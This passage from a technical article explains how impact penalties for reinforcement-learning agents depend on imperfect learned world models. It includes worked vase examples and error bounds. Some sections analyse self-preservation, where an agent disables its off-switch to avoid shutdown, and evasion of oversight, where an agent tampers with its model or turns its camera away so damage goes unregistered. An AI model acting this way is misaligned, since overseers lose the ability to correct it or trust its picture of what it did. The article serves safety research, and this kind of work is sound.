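# Impact penalties computed from an agent's own imperfect world model

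## What an impact penalty is and where the world model enters

An impact penalty is subtracted from an AI agent's reward and grows with how much the agent changes the world or its own ability to act in it. Researchers have proposed such penalties since the mid-2010s as a safeguard against badly specified goals. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so they penalize change in general and keep the penalty small enough that the agent still completes its task.

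An impact penalty penalizes an agent for changing the world, so the agent has to measure that change by predicting what its action will lead to and what would have happened otherwise. Outside toy problems, it makes both predictions with a world model, which is whatever it has learned that lets it predict what follows from its actions. Because that model is incomplete and partly wrong, any penalty the agent computes from it is too, to some degree.

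### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most work on impact penalties assumes reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, a full description of the situation. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $R(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The function $p$ is called the transition function, or the true dynamics, and the agent usually does not know it. The no-op, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing.

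Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, to take an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the subject, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is then the total discounted reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

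$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best next action, averaged over the states that might come next. There are two broad ways to find $Q$. A model-based agent learns $p$ and calculates $Q$ from it. A Q-learning agent instead stores an estimate of $Q$ for every state and action, without learning $p$. After each real step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached.

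### The vase in the robot's path

The standard example of a side effect, meaning a change an agent causes that its task did not require, comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also short electrical sockets or scrape walls. A reward function that covers only part of a large environment gives the agent no reason to preserve the rest, so the agent may cause a huge disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because a task's surroundings already reflect human preferences to some extent and a disruption moves them away from those preferences.

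Their first suggestion was to penalize change to the environment. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had the same idea in the form $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the goal, $R$ the impact and $\mu$ a scaling factor. Later authors settled on a version that works step by step:

$$\text{reward}_t = R_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, b_{t+1})$$

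Here $b_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the state to which the agent's actual state is compared. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two into a number, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that number counts. This is still the standard formulation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarizes the side-effects literature as methods that fix a baseline, often inaction, and penalize departures from it.

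The weight λ has to separate changes the task needs from changes it does not. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts the vase with an omelette. Walking around the vase takes the robot only a little longer, so a modest penalty is enough to make it do so. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty for that. Whether one value of λ works in both cases has to be tested empirically. Designers usually start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) notes that the useful range can be narrow, and that lowering λ in fixed steps can skip over it, taking the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

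### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Using it requires a record of that state but no prediction. However, the world also changes without the agent's involvement, so an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state has a reason to stop other people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant in which the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it.

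The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. Armstrong and Levinstein define it slightly differently, as the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. To make that possibility well defined, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Changes the agent did not cause appear in both the baseline and the actual world, so they cancel. But suppose the task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt that would carry it to destruction. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step that the vase stays whole. It can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

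*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing from its current state. It is penalized for each change only once, and doing nothing always has zero penalty. This baseline has become the usual choice, but it has problems. When an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the crash would have spilled it too. People also sometimes want an agent to offset its effects. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and lets in a wind that will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door and gets no credit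 for closing it.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by what the agent can still bring about. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$: it is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks by a discount factor for every step the shortest route takes, and is 0 if no route exists. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline:

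$$d_{RR}(s;b) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(b;y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big)$$

The averaging matters because a penalty based only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state reaches its maximum after any irreversible act. That earlier measure penalizes breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, reward functions that play no part in the task and serve only to measure impact. Each has its own Q-function. The penalty is the total change in how well the agent could pursue them, divided by how well it could pursue them after doing nothing:

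$$d_{AUP}(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Relative reachability is roughly a special case of AUP, with one auxiliary reward for each state and a penalty only on losses. Standard AUP also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that avoids shutdown increases the auxiliary reward it can expect, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover that increase.

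A small example illustrates both. A robot at point A must get to point B, and the vase is between them. The robot is at A or B and the vase is whole or broken, so the world has four states. Going straight takes one step and breaks the vase. Going around also takes one step and leaves the vase whole, but uses more energy. The task reward is 10 for arriving by the straight route and 9 for arriving by the long one. The robot can take either route in either direction, nothing moves by itself, and nobody can mend the vase. Under stepwise inaction, the baseline is the state where the robot is still at A and the vase is whole.

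All four states are reachable from that baseline, but once the vase is broken, only the two with a broken vase are. Without discounting, relative reachability therefore gives the straight route a penalty of 0.5, because it loses two of the four states, and the long way a penalty of 0, because it loses none. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the penalties are 0.475 and 0.0475. The long way's penalty is no longer zero because getting back from B to A takes a step.

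For AUP, take two auxiliary rewards and γ = 0.9. The first reward is 1 for every step that begins with the vase whole. Doing nothing has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Going straight gets the reward only once, so its Q-value is 1, a change of 9. The second reward is 1 for every step that begins with the robot at B. Its Q-value is 8.1 if the robot waits one step at A before setting off and 9 if it leaves now by either route, a change of 0.9. The total change is therefore 9.9 for the straight route and 0.9 for the long way, and the divisor is 10 + 8.1 = 18.1.

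| | Straight, breaking the vase | Around the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 | 9 |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | 0.5 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, discount 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.0475 |
| AUP | 0.547 | 0.050 |

With either AUP or undiscounted relative reachability, the robot takes the long way around once λ passes roughly 2. But with AUP, if λ is above 181, the penalty exceeds the reward even on the long way, and the robot stays at A.

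### Where a learned model replaces the truth

All of those numbers were calculated from exact knowledge of what each action does. A real agent has to estimate the same quantities from experience, and it does so in four places.

The baseline is the part of an impact penalty where a world model is hardest to avoid. Every baseline except the starting state requires a forecast. Stepwise inaction requires predicting what the world does if the agent does nothing for a moment. The inaction baseline requires predicting a whole history in which the agent never acted, and that history gets longer and harder to check the longer the agent runs. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of the environment for this step and left computing the baseline without one to future work. *Look Back* (2026) trains a model of what would have followed from a different action, but uses it to help an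 agent work out which of its actions deserve credit for a reward. It also repeats the standard warning that a model of limited capacity makes errors, especially when the world is big.

The penalty also depends on the outcome of the action itself. An agent that learns from penalties only after acting can observe the resulting state, but an agent that plans has to predict that state before it acts. For an irreversible action, only the prediction is useful, because the agent can't undo the outcome after observing it.

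The demand on the model grows fastest with delayed effects. Putting a vase on a conveyor belt changes almost nothing at first, but the vase breaks a few steps later. Turner and colleagues work through a sharper case, in which someone will switch an agent off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. With a single auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent is on, disabling the switch now has a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Doing nothing now has a value of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, nearly as much, because the Q-function is calculated as if the agent will act well from the next step on, when it can still disable the switch. The difference is 1. Comparing disabling the switch with actually being off would give a difference of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the discount of 0.996 used in their experiments.

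Their fix is a rollout in which the agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, simulates doing nothing throughout, and compares the Q-values at the end of each simulation. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two simulated futures at every step and add up the differences, discounting later ones. Both methods need a simulator or a model, and errors at each predicted step carry over into the steps after it. A perfect model would not solve every problem. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent that does nothing after its first simulated action can jump but cannot plan its landing, so ordinary sequences of actions may look worse than they are.

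The remaining quantity is the value of the final states, meaning how reachable other states are from them or how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary reward. Even the early experiments relied on learning for this. Krakovna and colleagues started every agent assuming that no state is reachable from any other, and updated that assumption with each transition the agent made. The first visit to any new state therefore looks irreversible, and a state the agent has never visited adds nothing to the penalty, whatever happens to it. Turner and colleagues' agents learned their auxiliary Q-values by trial and error, and even the agents that planned with perfect models used those learned values at the ends of their rollouts. More recent work also relies on learned values. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages the harmful differences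 between acting and doing nothing across several Q-functions, using values the agent has estimated in situations it imagines.

### A Q-function is also a prediction

An agent without an explicit simulator can still be wrong about how the world works, because the transition function is part of the Bellman equation that defines $Q$. Q-learning replaces the average over possible next states with an average over the next states the agent happened to see. If the vase never broke during training, the stored values don't reflect that it can break. This mistake is harder to find than one in a simulator, because an engineer can run a simulator to see what it predicts for the vase, while a Q-value is a single number that combines predictions about the vase, the floor and everything else.

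For this reason, "world model" has to cover value estimates as well as simulators, which current usage allows. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) counts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, and notes that even a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, can contain a model implicitly. Zhu adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. This is convenient for planning but can be a problem for an impact penalty, because side effects tend to involve whatever the task gave the agent no reason to learn.

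A capable agent has a world model whether or not anyone built one in. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of goals with many steps, an outside observer can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The reconstruction gets more accurate as the agent gets better or its goals get longer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to agents that act partly at random, though the observer recovers a poorer model from them.

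The error bound that Richens and colleagues derive is loose for rare events. For an agent that performs perfectly on goals of up to 51 sub-goals in a row, the bound allows an error of about 0.02 in the estimated probability of a transition whose true probability is 0.01. That error is twice the true probability, so the agent's behaviour may be consistent with the event never happening. The proof also assumes that every state can be reached from every other. A world in which vases break and stay broken violates that assumption, and impact penalties are mainly meant to discourage irreversible changes of that kind.

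### How Naiff and Goel put the problem

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, March 2023), a short review, states the difficulty most clearly. It divides the design of a low-impact agent into a baseline problem, an impact-measure problem and a world-model problem. Most of the literature deals with the first two and states its formulas as if the transition function were available. Naiff and Goel write that no agent will ever have the true transition function of the universe, so an agent will compute both the baseline and the deviation from it in its own model, which is "necessarily imperfect". Any gap in the model therefore affects both sides of the comparison, and the agent cannot check one against the other.

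Naiff and Goel suggest studying this in a setting where the agent sees only a stream of observations, never the state. Its world model is a learned function that takes the history so far and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation. The agent has to work out the baseline and the impact from this function. Naiff and Goel worry that the meaning of "low impact" may shift as the model improves, and that the agent can lower its penalty by changing the model instead of its behaviour, which is model tampering. They consider these questions as important as the choice of baseline and measure, and say their section on them is short because they found so little to review.

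The vase example shows three distinct kinds of failure. Under AUP with λ = 5 and correct predictions, the straight route scores 7.27 and the long way scores 8.75, so the robot goes around.

Now suppose the robot's model gives the vase a 10 percent chance of breaking, when it is in fact certain to break. The estimated penalty for the straight route falls from 0.547 to 0.099, the route's score rises to 9.50, and the robot takes that route and breaks the vase. This error is a wrong estimate, because the model includes the effect but gives it the wrong probability.

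A model can also omit an effect entirely. Suppose it tracks the robot's location but has no variable for the vase. The model then has only two states, A and B, each reachable from the other, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is zero for both routes. It contains no estimate of the effect on the vase to correct, and nothing in the agent's calculations indicates that one is missing.

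The last kind of error is distortion that serves the agent. The robot might turn its camera away whenever it takes the straight route, so that its model never registers a breakage. The resulting error could look just like a wrong estimate or a missing effect, but it arises because the robot scores better for making it. Ordinary errors can push the estimated penalty up or down, and some make an agent too timid, whereas these distortions push it down. More experience of broken vases will usually correct a wrong estimate, but it doesn't help a model that has no way to represent them, and it can't be relied on when the agent influences which experiences it has.

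## How errors in the model become errors in the penalty

If the model gives a vase that is certain to break only a 10 percent chance of breaking, the robot's penalty falls by more than four fifths. Other errors of the same size do no harm. For every auxiliary reward, AUP calculates |Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅)|, the absolute difference between two predictions. Both the subtraction and the absolute value affect how an error in the model changes the penalty.

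### The error in a difference

Suppose each estimated Q-value is off by at most ε, and write $e_a$ and $e_\varnothing$ for the errors in the two estimates. The estimated difference equals the true difference plus $e_a - e_\varnothing$. Dropping the sign can't make that gap any wider, so

$$\Big|\,|\hat Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,\varnothing)| - |Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)|\,\Big| \;\le\; |e_a - e_\varnothing| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon$$

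Turner and colleagues use this inequality to prove that the AUP penalty converges to its correct value as Q-learning converges. The proof assumes that the agent never stops exploring, so it covers only the end point of learning and does not give the size of the error for an agent that stops earlier.

The penalty is off by the full 2ε only if the two errors have opposite signs. Errors with the same sign cancel at least partly. For example, an auxiliary Q-function that is 5 too high for every action in a room still gives the right differences there. Such a shared error does not cancel in the divisor of the AUP formula, which is a sum of no-op values. If that sum is 50% too large, every penalty is a third too small.

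Cancellation matters because the differences are small compared with the values. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, took AUP from small grids to SafeLife, a much larger game world, with a discount of 0.97. At that discount, rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to a value of 33.3. They also prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in $k$ steps, the values of those states differ by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. For a change that takes one step to undo, this bound is 1. The penalty for such an action may therefore be a difference of less than 1 between two numbers near 30, and a 3 percent error in either number can exceed that difference. They suggest that an agent could learn the difference from inaction directly instead of learning two large values and subtracting them, but leave this to future work.

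### How noise turns into penalty

Random errors that average to zero in the Q-values don't average to zero in the penalty, because the absolute value turns negative errors into positive ones. If two Q-values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of √2 and an average absolute value of 2/√π, or about 1.13. An action that changes nothing therefore has an expected penalty of about 1.13.

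| True change in the auxiliary value | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 3.02 |

Model errors barely change the penalty for large effects, but they make small effects hard to detect. A real change of 0.5 raises the expected penalty by only 0.07. If an agent compares a harmless action with one whose true impact is 0.5, in the same state and with a separate error for each action, it will give the harmless action the larger penalty about 48 percent of the time.

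Adding more auxiliary rewards makes the error in the penalty less variable but doesn't lower its average. With 30 rewards and independent errors, a harmless action still gets an average penalty of 1.13. The standard deviation falls from 0.85 to 0.16, which is still more than twice the gap of 0.07. Penalizing only losses, as relative reachability does, would halve the average penalty to 0.56.

Noise doesn't affect the no-op's penalty, which is an estimate minus itself and so is zero however bad the estimate is. Noise therefore adds to the expected penalty only when the agent acts. In the earlier example of the robot and the vase, errors of this size in all the Q-values (leaving the divisor exact) raise the expected AUP penalty for the harmless detour from 0.050 to 0.137, while the penalty for breaking the vase rises only from 0.547 to 0.572. On average the robot still prefers the detour, but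 it now freezes once λ passes about 66 instead of 181.

### From a 1 percent model error to a large value error

The errors in that example were simply assumed. To find out how large they could be, one needs a rule that converts errors in the transition function into errors in value. The standard one is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the model's rewards. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest L1 error in its transitions, meaning the sum, over all possible next states, of the gaps between the predicted and the true probability. Then for any policy and any starting state:

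$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Designers write the auxiliary rewards themselves, so $\epsilon_R$ can be zero. With γ = 0.97 and $\epsilon_T$ = 0.02, the bound is 0.0194/0.0018, or about 10.8, against a maximum value of 33.3. An L1 error of 0.02 means that the model assigns 1 percent of the probability to the wrong next states at each step. Even for a model this accurate, the lemma guarantees only that no value is off by more than about a third of the maximum.

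The square in the denominator has a simple origin. The model can go wrong at every step, and each time it goes wrong it can misjudge all the reward from then on. Lobel and Parr point out that this counts too much, since a prediction that has already gone astray can't go astray again. When the rewards are known exactly, their corrected bound works out to

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma+\gamma\epsilon_T/2)}$$

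which gives 8.1 for the same numbers, or about a quarter of the scale. They prove that no smaller bound is possible. At a discount of 0.996, which the original AUP experiments used, the older formula gives 622 when the largest possible value is 250, so it's useless there. The corrected one gives 178, which isn't much comfort.

A vase illustrates Lobel and Parr's worst case. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step that begins with the vase whole. An undisturbed vase lasts forever and has a value of 33.3, but the model gives it a 1 percent chance of falling apart by itself at each step, which lowers the value to 25.2. If the robot walks around the vase, the Q-values of that action and of the no-op contain the same error, so it cancels. If the robot breaks the vase, only the no-op's Q-value contains the error. The estimated loss is then 24.2 instead of 32.3, so the penalty for breaking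 the vase is a quarter too low.

The lemma holds for every policy, including the best one, so it applies to the Q-functions in AUP. The corrected bound and the 2ε rule together allow the penalty for one auxiliary reward to be off by as much as 16. Real model errors seldom all push the penalty in the worst direction, so it should typically be off by much less. But a designer who knows only that the model is 99 percent right can't rule out an error of 16.

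### Errors in long rollouts

An agent that simulates the future step by step feeds each predicted state back into the model, so later predictions start from slightly wrong places. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a proof that if each single prediction is off by at most ε, the error after $k$ steps is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

$L$ is the largest factor by which the real dynamics can multiply the distance between two states in one step. If $L$ is 1, the limit on the error after nine steps is 9ε. If $L$ is 1.5, it is about 75ε. If $L$ is below 1, it levels off as the number of steps grows. $L$ is very large for a vase at the edge of a table, because moving it a millimetre can make the difference between it staying put and falling. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise lists contact, sudden jumps in the dynamics and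 partial views of the scene as the conditions that make long rollouts brittle.

Recent measurements show less error than the formula might suggest. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares a model's rollouts with real recordings and reports the model's error as a percentage of the error from a static forecast, which assumes that nothing will move. The model's error was 6.6 percent after 5 environment steps, 9 percent after 25 and 18.9 percent after 75. The static forecast probably gets worse with time too, which would mean the absolute error grew faster than these percentages, but the model's predictions did not collapse.

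The model's architecture strongly affects how quickly its errors grow. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found that one model's predictions for a simulated running robot exploded within about 10 steps. With layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals, the predictions stayed bounded. By also stopping each rollout where the model became too uncertain, the researchers routinely used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps.

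Skipping the intermediate steps can also reduce prediction error. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses robot recordings to compare a model that chains up to 16 short predictions with one that predicts the end state in a single jump. The single jump was more accurate for predictions 1.5 seconds or more ahead.

### Actions the agent has hardly tried

These results mostly come from behaviour similar to what the models were trained on, but an impact penalty has to work on behaviour unlike the training data. Ni and colleagues cite a standard bound on the error in a transition estimated from counts, which shrinks with the square root of the number of times the transition appears in the data. The bound is 50 times looser for an action with 4 examples than for one with 10,000, and there is no bound for an action with no examples.

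Destructive actions are likely to be rare in the model's training data. People who record demonstrations don't smash things, a competent agent rarely has a reason to, and a vase breaks only once. Turner and colleagues avoided the problem in their small grid worlds by letting the agent act at random for the first 4,000 of 6,000 training episodes, so it could learn what its destructive actions did, but nobody will let a factory robot explore that freely.

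In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models on combinations of position and action that were rare in training, although each position and each action lay within the training range. They trained the models on expert recordings of one task and tested them on another task in the same environment. In one pair, the experts push a block to a target, and the test requires moving around without touching the block. To rule out problems with vision, they gave some of the predictors the exact state of the world. These predictors did nearly as well as before, and sometimes better, when the new task involved free movement. Their errors often rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000 when it involved contact with objects, which is also how a robot would cause damage such as breaking a vase.

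Nam and colleagues also tested how much a model's predictions depend on the action. In expert recordings the state nearly determines the action, so a model can predict the next state quite well without using the action. They kept the state fixed, substituted other actions and measured how far the model's internal prediction moved. It moved less in situations where the experts had nearly always behaved the same way. They warn that low sensitivity to the action doesn't by itself make a prediction wrong. But a model that didn't use the action at all would predict the same future for breaking the vase and for doing nothing, so the penalty would be zero. The cancellation that removes shared errors would also remove the real effect.

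The no-op has the same problem, because experts seldom stand still in the middle of a task. A model trained on their behavior may predict that an idle agent keeps heading for the block, in which case the baseline already includes part of what the agent was going to do. Inaction may also be rare in the data because it's dangerous. Few recordings of sensible driving, for example, would show what happens when the driver does nothing.

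An error in the no-op value does more damage than an error in any other single value, since the agent compares every other action with it. Suppose that doing nothing has a true value of 10 for some auxiliary reward, but the model estimates 7. A harmless action, correctly valued at 10, then gets a penalty of 3, while an action that destroys something and lowers the value to 7 gets a penalty of 0. The penalty favors the destructive action even though the model valued both actions correctly.

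Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal these problems. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested a model on data increasingly unlike the expert recordings it had learned from, ending with random behaviour in scenes with altered colours and shapes. Prediction error rose along the way, but its size was little help in telling plans that worked from plans that failed. In a separate test, changing only the background colour cut one model's success rate from 50.8 to 6 percent. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports on three versions of a model whose one-step errors differed by a factor of up to seven. On the longer task, the two most accurate versions planned worse than a control that acted at random. There were only three versions, and they also differed in how much history they took in, so accuracy may not explain the result.

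An impact penalty has to be about the right size, because the agent weighs it against a reward. Planning is less demanding in this respect. A planner needs only one sequence of actions that works, as Nam and colleagues note, and in open space there are many, so it can tolerate imperfect predictions.

### Delayed effects and what the agent does in the rollout

Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked nine steps ahead to catch delayed effects. The exact length of the rollout made little difference to their results as long as it was long enough for the effect to happen, but those agents had perfect models. With a learned model, each extra step may catch another delayed effect, but it also adds another chance of a prediction error.

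A comparison at one future moment misses whatever happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by using a discounted sum over all later steps. But at a discount of 0.99, 78 percent of the total weight falls on predictions 25 or more steps ahead, where a learned model is least accurate. Their efficient way of computing the sum also assumes a deterministic world, so they couldn't use it in the off-switch environment, which isn't deterministic.

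Short rollouts also have a drawback, because the value of everything after the rollout ends has to come from a learned Q-function, which has its own errors. Ni and colleagues found the same trade-off in ordinary task learning. When they cut rollouts off earlier, at the strictest setting they tried, performance fell to near zero on 16 datasets because the agents greatly overestimated the value of the states where the rollouts stopped. Longer rollouts relied more on the model and less on those values, and worked better. Whether the same holds for auxiliary values in an impact penalty depends on whether the model or the Q-function is less accurate, which will vary between systems.

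The designer also has to decide what the agent does in the simulation after its first action. Usually it does nothing. This separates the effect of one action from the effects of later ones, but it requires the model to predict long periods of inactivity that the training data may not cover. Lindner and colleagues suggest using the agent's current policy instead. This would let a jumping agent land, and should keep the simulation closer to behaviour the training data covers. The second version of the simulation lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* supports the latter point, because its bound has one term for the model's error on the data and another for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data.

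Using the current policy also causes problems. If both simulated futures follow it, and it disables the off-switch whenever it can, the agent disables the switch now in one future and a step later in the other. The two futures end up alike, and almost all of the penalty disappears. If the agent instead follows its policy only in the future where it acts, and does nothing in the other, the comparison includes everything it goes on to do. It would then be penalized for the same later effects at each step leading up to them. Neither version is clearly better than a policy of doing nothing, and the choice probably has to depend on the task.

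If the model draws random events separately for the two futures, the futures will differ even when the action has no effect, which produces another noise floor. Using the same random draws for both removes much of this noise. In a chaotic world, though, even a tiny action changes everything that follows, so even a perfect model would show a large difference. Lindner and colleagues favour Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, instead of two particular histories, but they knew of no working method built on it.

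### What wrong penalties do to behaviour

A penalty that is too high makes an agent take unnecessary detours, leave useful things undone or stop altogether. A penalty that is too low lets the agent do damage for a small gain on the task. An agent that overestimates the impact of opening a drawer leaves it shut, so it never gathers the experience that would correct the estimate. An agent that underestimates the impact of walking into a vase corrects its estimate only after the vase is broken, and only if its model can register the breakage.

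Learned values for unfamiliar actions tend to be too high. The Bellman equation takes the maximum over the next actions, which tends to select overestimates, and for unfamiliar actions the agent has no data to correct them. In AUP, this can hide a loss of value. In the robot example, breaking the vase lowers the value of the first auxiliary reward from 10 to 1, but if the agent estimates the lower value as 10 too, the penalty on that reward disappears. An agent that searches through many plans will also tend to choose plans whose penalties its model underestimates, so errors that are harmless on average may do harm in the plan it picks.

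Designers usually respond to bad behaviour by adjusting λ. This works if every penalty is wrong by the same factor. For example, if every penalty is half as large as it should be, doubling λ corrects them all. But λ multiplies the errors along with the real impacts, so it cannot change the order of the penalties. When the no-op value is wrongly set at 7, the harmless action has a penalty of 3λ and the destructive one has none, so raising λ only increases the destructive action's advantage.

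Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the same thing happens for a different reason. The penalty measures the waste's mass but not its toxicity, so it is lower for a small amount of poison than for a larger amount of oxygen. With a high λ the plant shuts down, and with a lower one it may release the poison. No value in between makes it release the oxygen instead.

In Turner and colleagues' off-switch experiment, the penalty was computed over too short a horizon. Their version of AUP without rollouts underestimated the impact of disabling the switch, so the agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. But reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, which incurs a penalty of exactly λ, while the reward for reaching the goal is 1. Any λ large enough to protect the switch therefore also stopped the agent from finishing its task.

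## Effects the model does not represent

In the chemical plant example, no value of λ helps, because the penalty ignores toxicity. Any penalty computed from a world model that leaves out an effect has the same problem.

### Two outcomes with one representation

Large learned models rarely work with the full state. An encoder φ turns each situation $s$ into a latent representation $z = φ(s)$, a compressed description, and the model makes all its predictions in terms of $z$. Suppose two actions lead to different outcomes $s_1$ and $s_2$, but $φ(s_1) = φ(s_2)$. Then for any baseline $b$, deviation measure $d$ and penalty weight λ,

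$$\lambda \, d(φ(s_1);\, φ(b)) = \lambda \, d(φ(s_2);\, φ(b))$$

because the same two inputs go into $d$ on both sides. That is the whole proof. Longer rollouts don't help, since the model starts them from $z$ and so predicts the same future for both outcomes. If an outcome shares its representation with the baseline, any measure that gives zero for no change also gives zero for that outcome.

The proof assumes that an action affects the penalty only through its predicted outcome. A Q-function trained on auxiliary rewards measured outside the model can partly escape this result, because it can assign a low value to the action itself. Real encoders also seldom give two situations exactly the same representation. But if $d$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the representation, then two outcomes a distance δ apart get penalties that differ by at most λKδ, so breaking a vase has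 little effect on the penalty if it barely changes the representation.

In a simple example, the state of the world is two bits. The first is 1 when the task is done, and the second is 1 while the vase is intact. The robot starts at (0,1) and gets a reward of 10 for the straight route, 9 for the detour and 0 for doing nothing. The deviation measure counts the bits that differ from the baseline. The example compares a model that keeps both bits with one whose encoder keeps only the first.

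| Action | Outcome | Deviation, both bits kept | Deviation, only the task bit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, breaking the vase | (1,0) | 2 | 1 |
| Around the vase | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | (0,1) | 0 | 0 |

With both bits, the routes score 10 − 2λ and 9 − λ, so the robot goes around for any λ between 1 and 9. With only the task bit, they score 10 − λ and 9 − λ, so the straight route always scores 1 higher. The robot therefore breaks the vase for any λ below 10 and does nothing for any λ above 10. A different deviation measure could change the λ above which the robot does nothing, but no λ would make it go around.

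An engineer who tested how well the second model predicts its own representation would find no errors. *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation with Contrastive Fourier Features* (2021) gives a less obvious example of a representation that preserves every reward and predicts its own next value without error. An agent that uses it to learn to imitate an expert still does much worse than the expert, because the representation treats different states as the same.

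### Models trained to predict reward

A world model may leave out a vase because its designers meant it to discard such details. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) orders world models by what they discard, from those that reproduce whole images to those that keep only what they need to calculate value. Kim argues that a representation improves by keeping what its purpose requires and discarding what interferes, and that keeping more does not in itself make it better. This is sensible advice for planning, but an impact penalty needs a representation that keeps whatever people might care about, and measuring impact is not among the six purposes Kim lists.

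The clearest theory of what a planning model may discard comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A planner uses its model to perform Bellman updates. For a policy π and a function $v$ that gives every state a value, the update is

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

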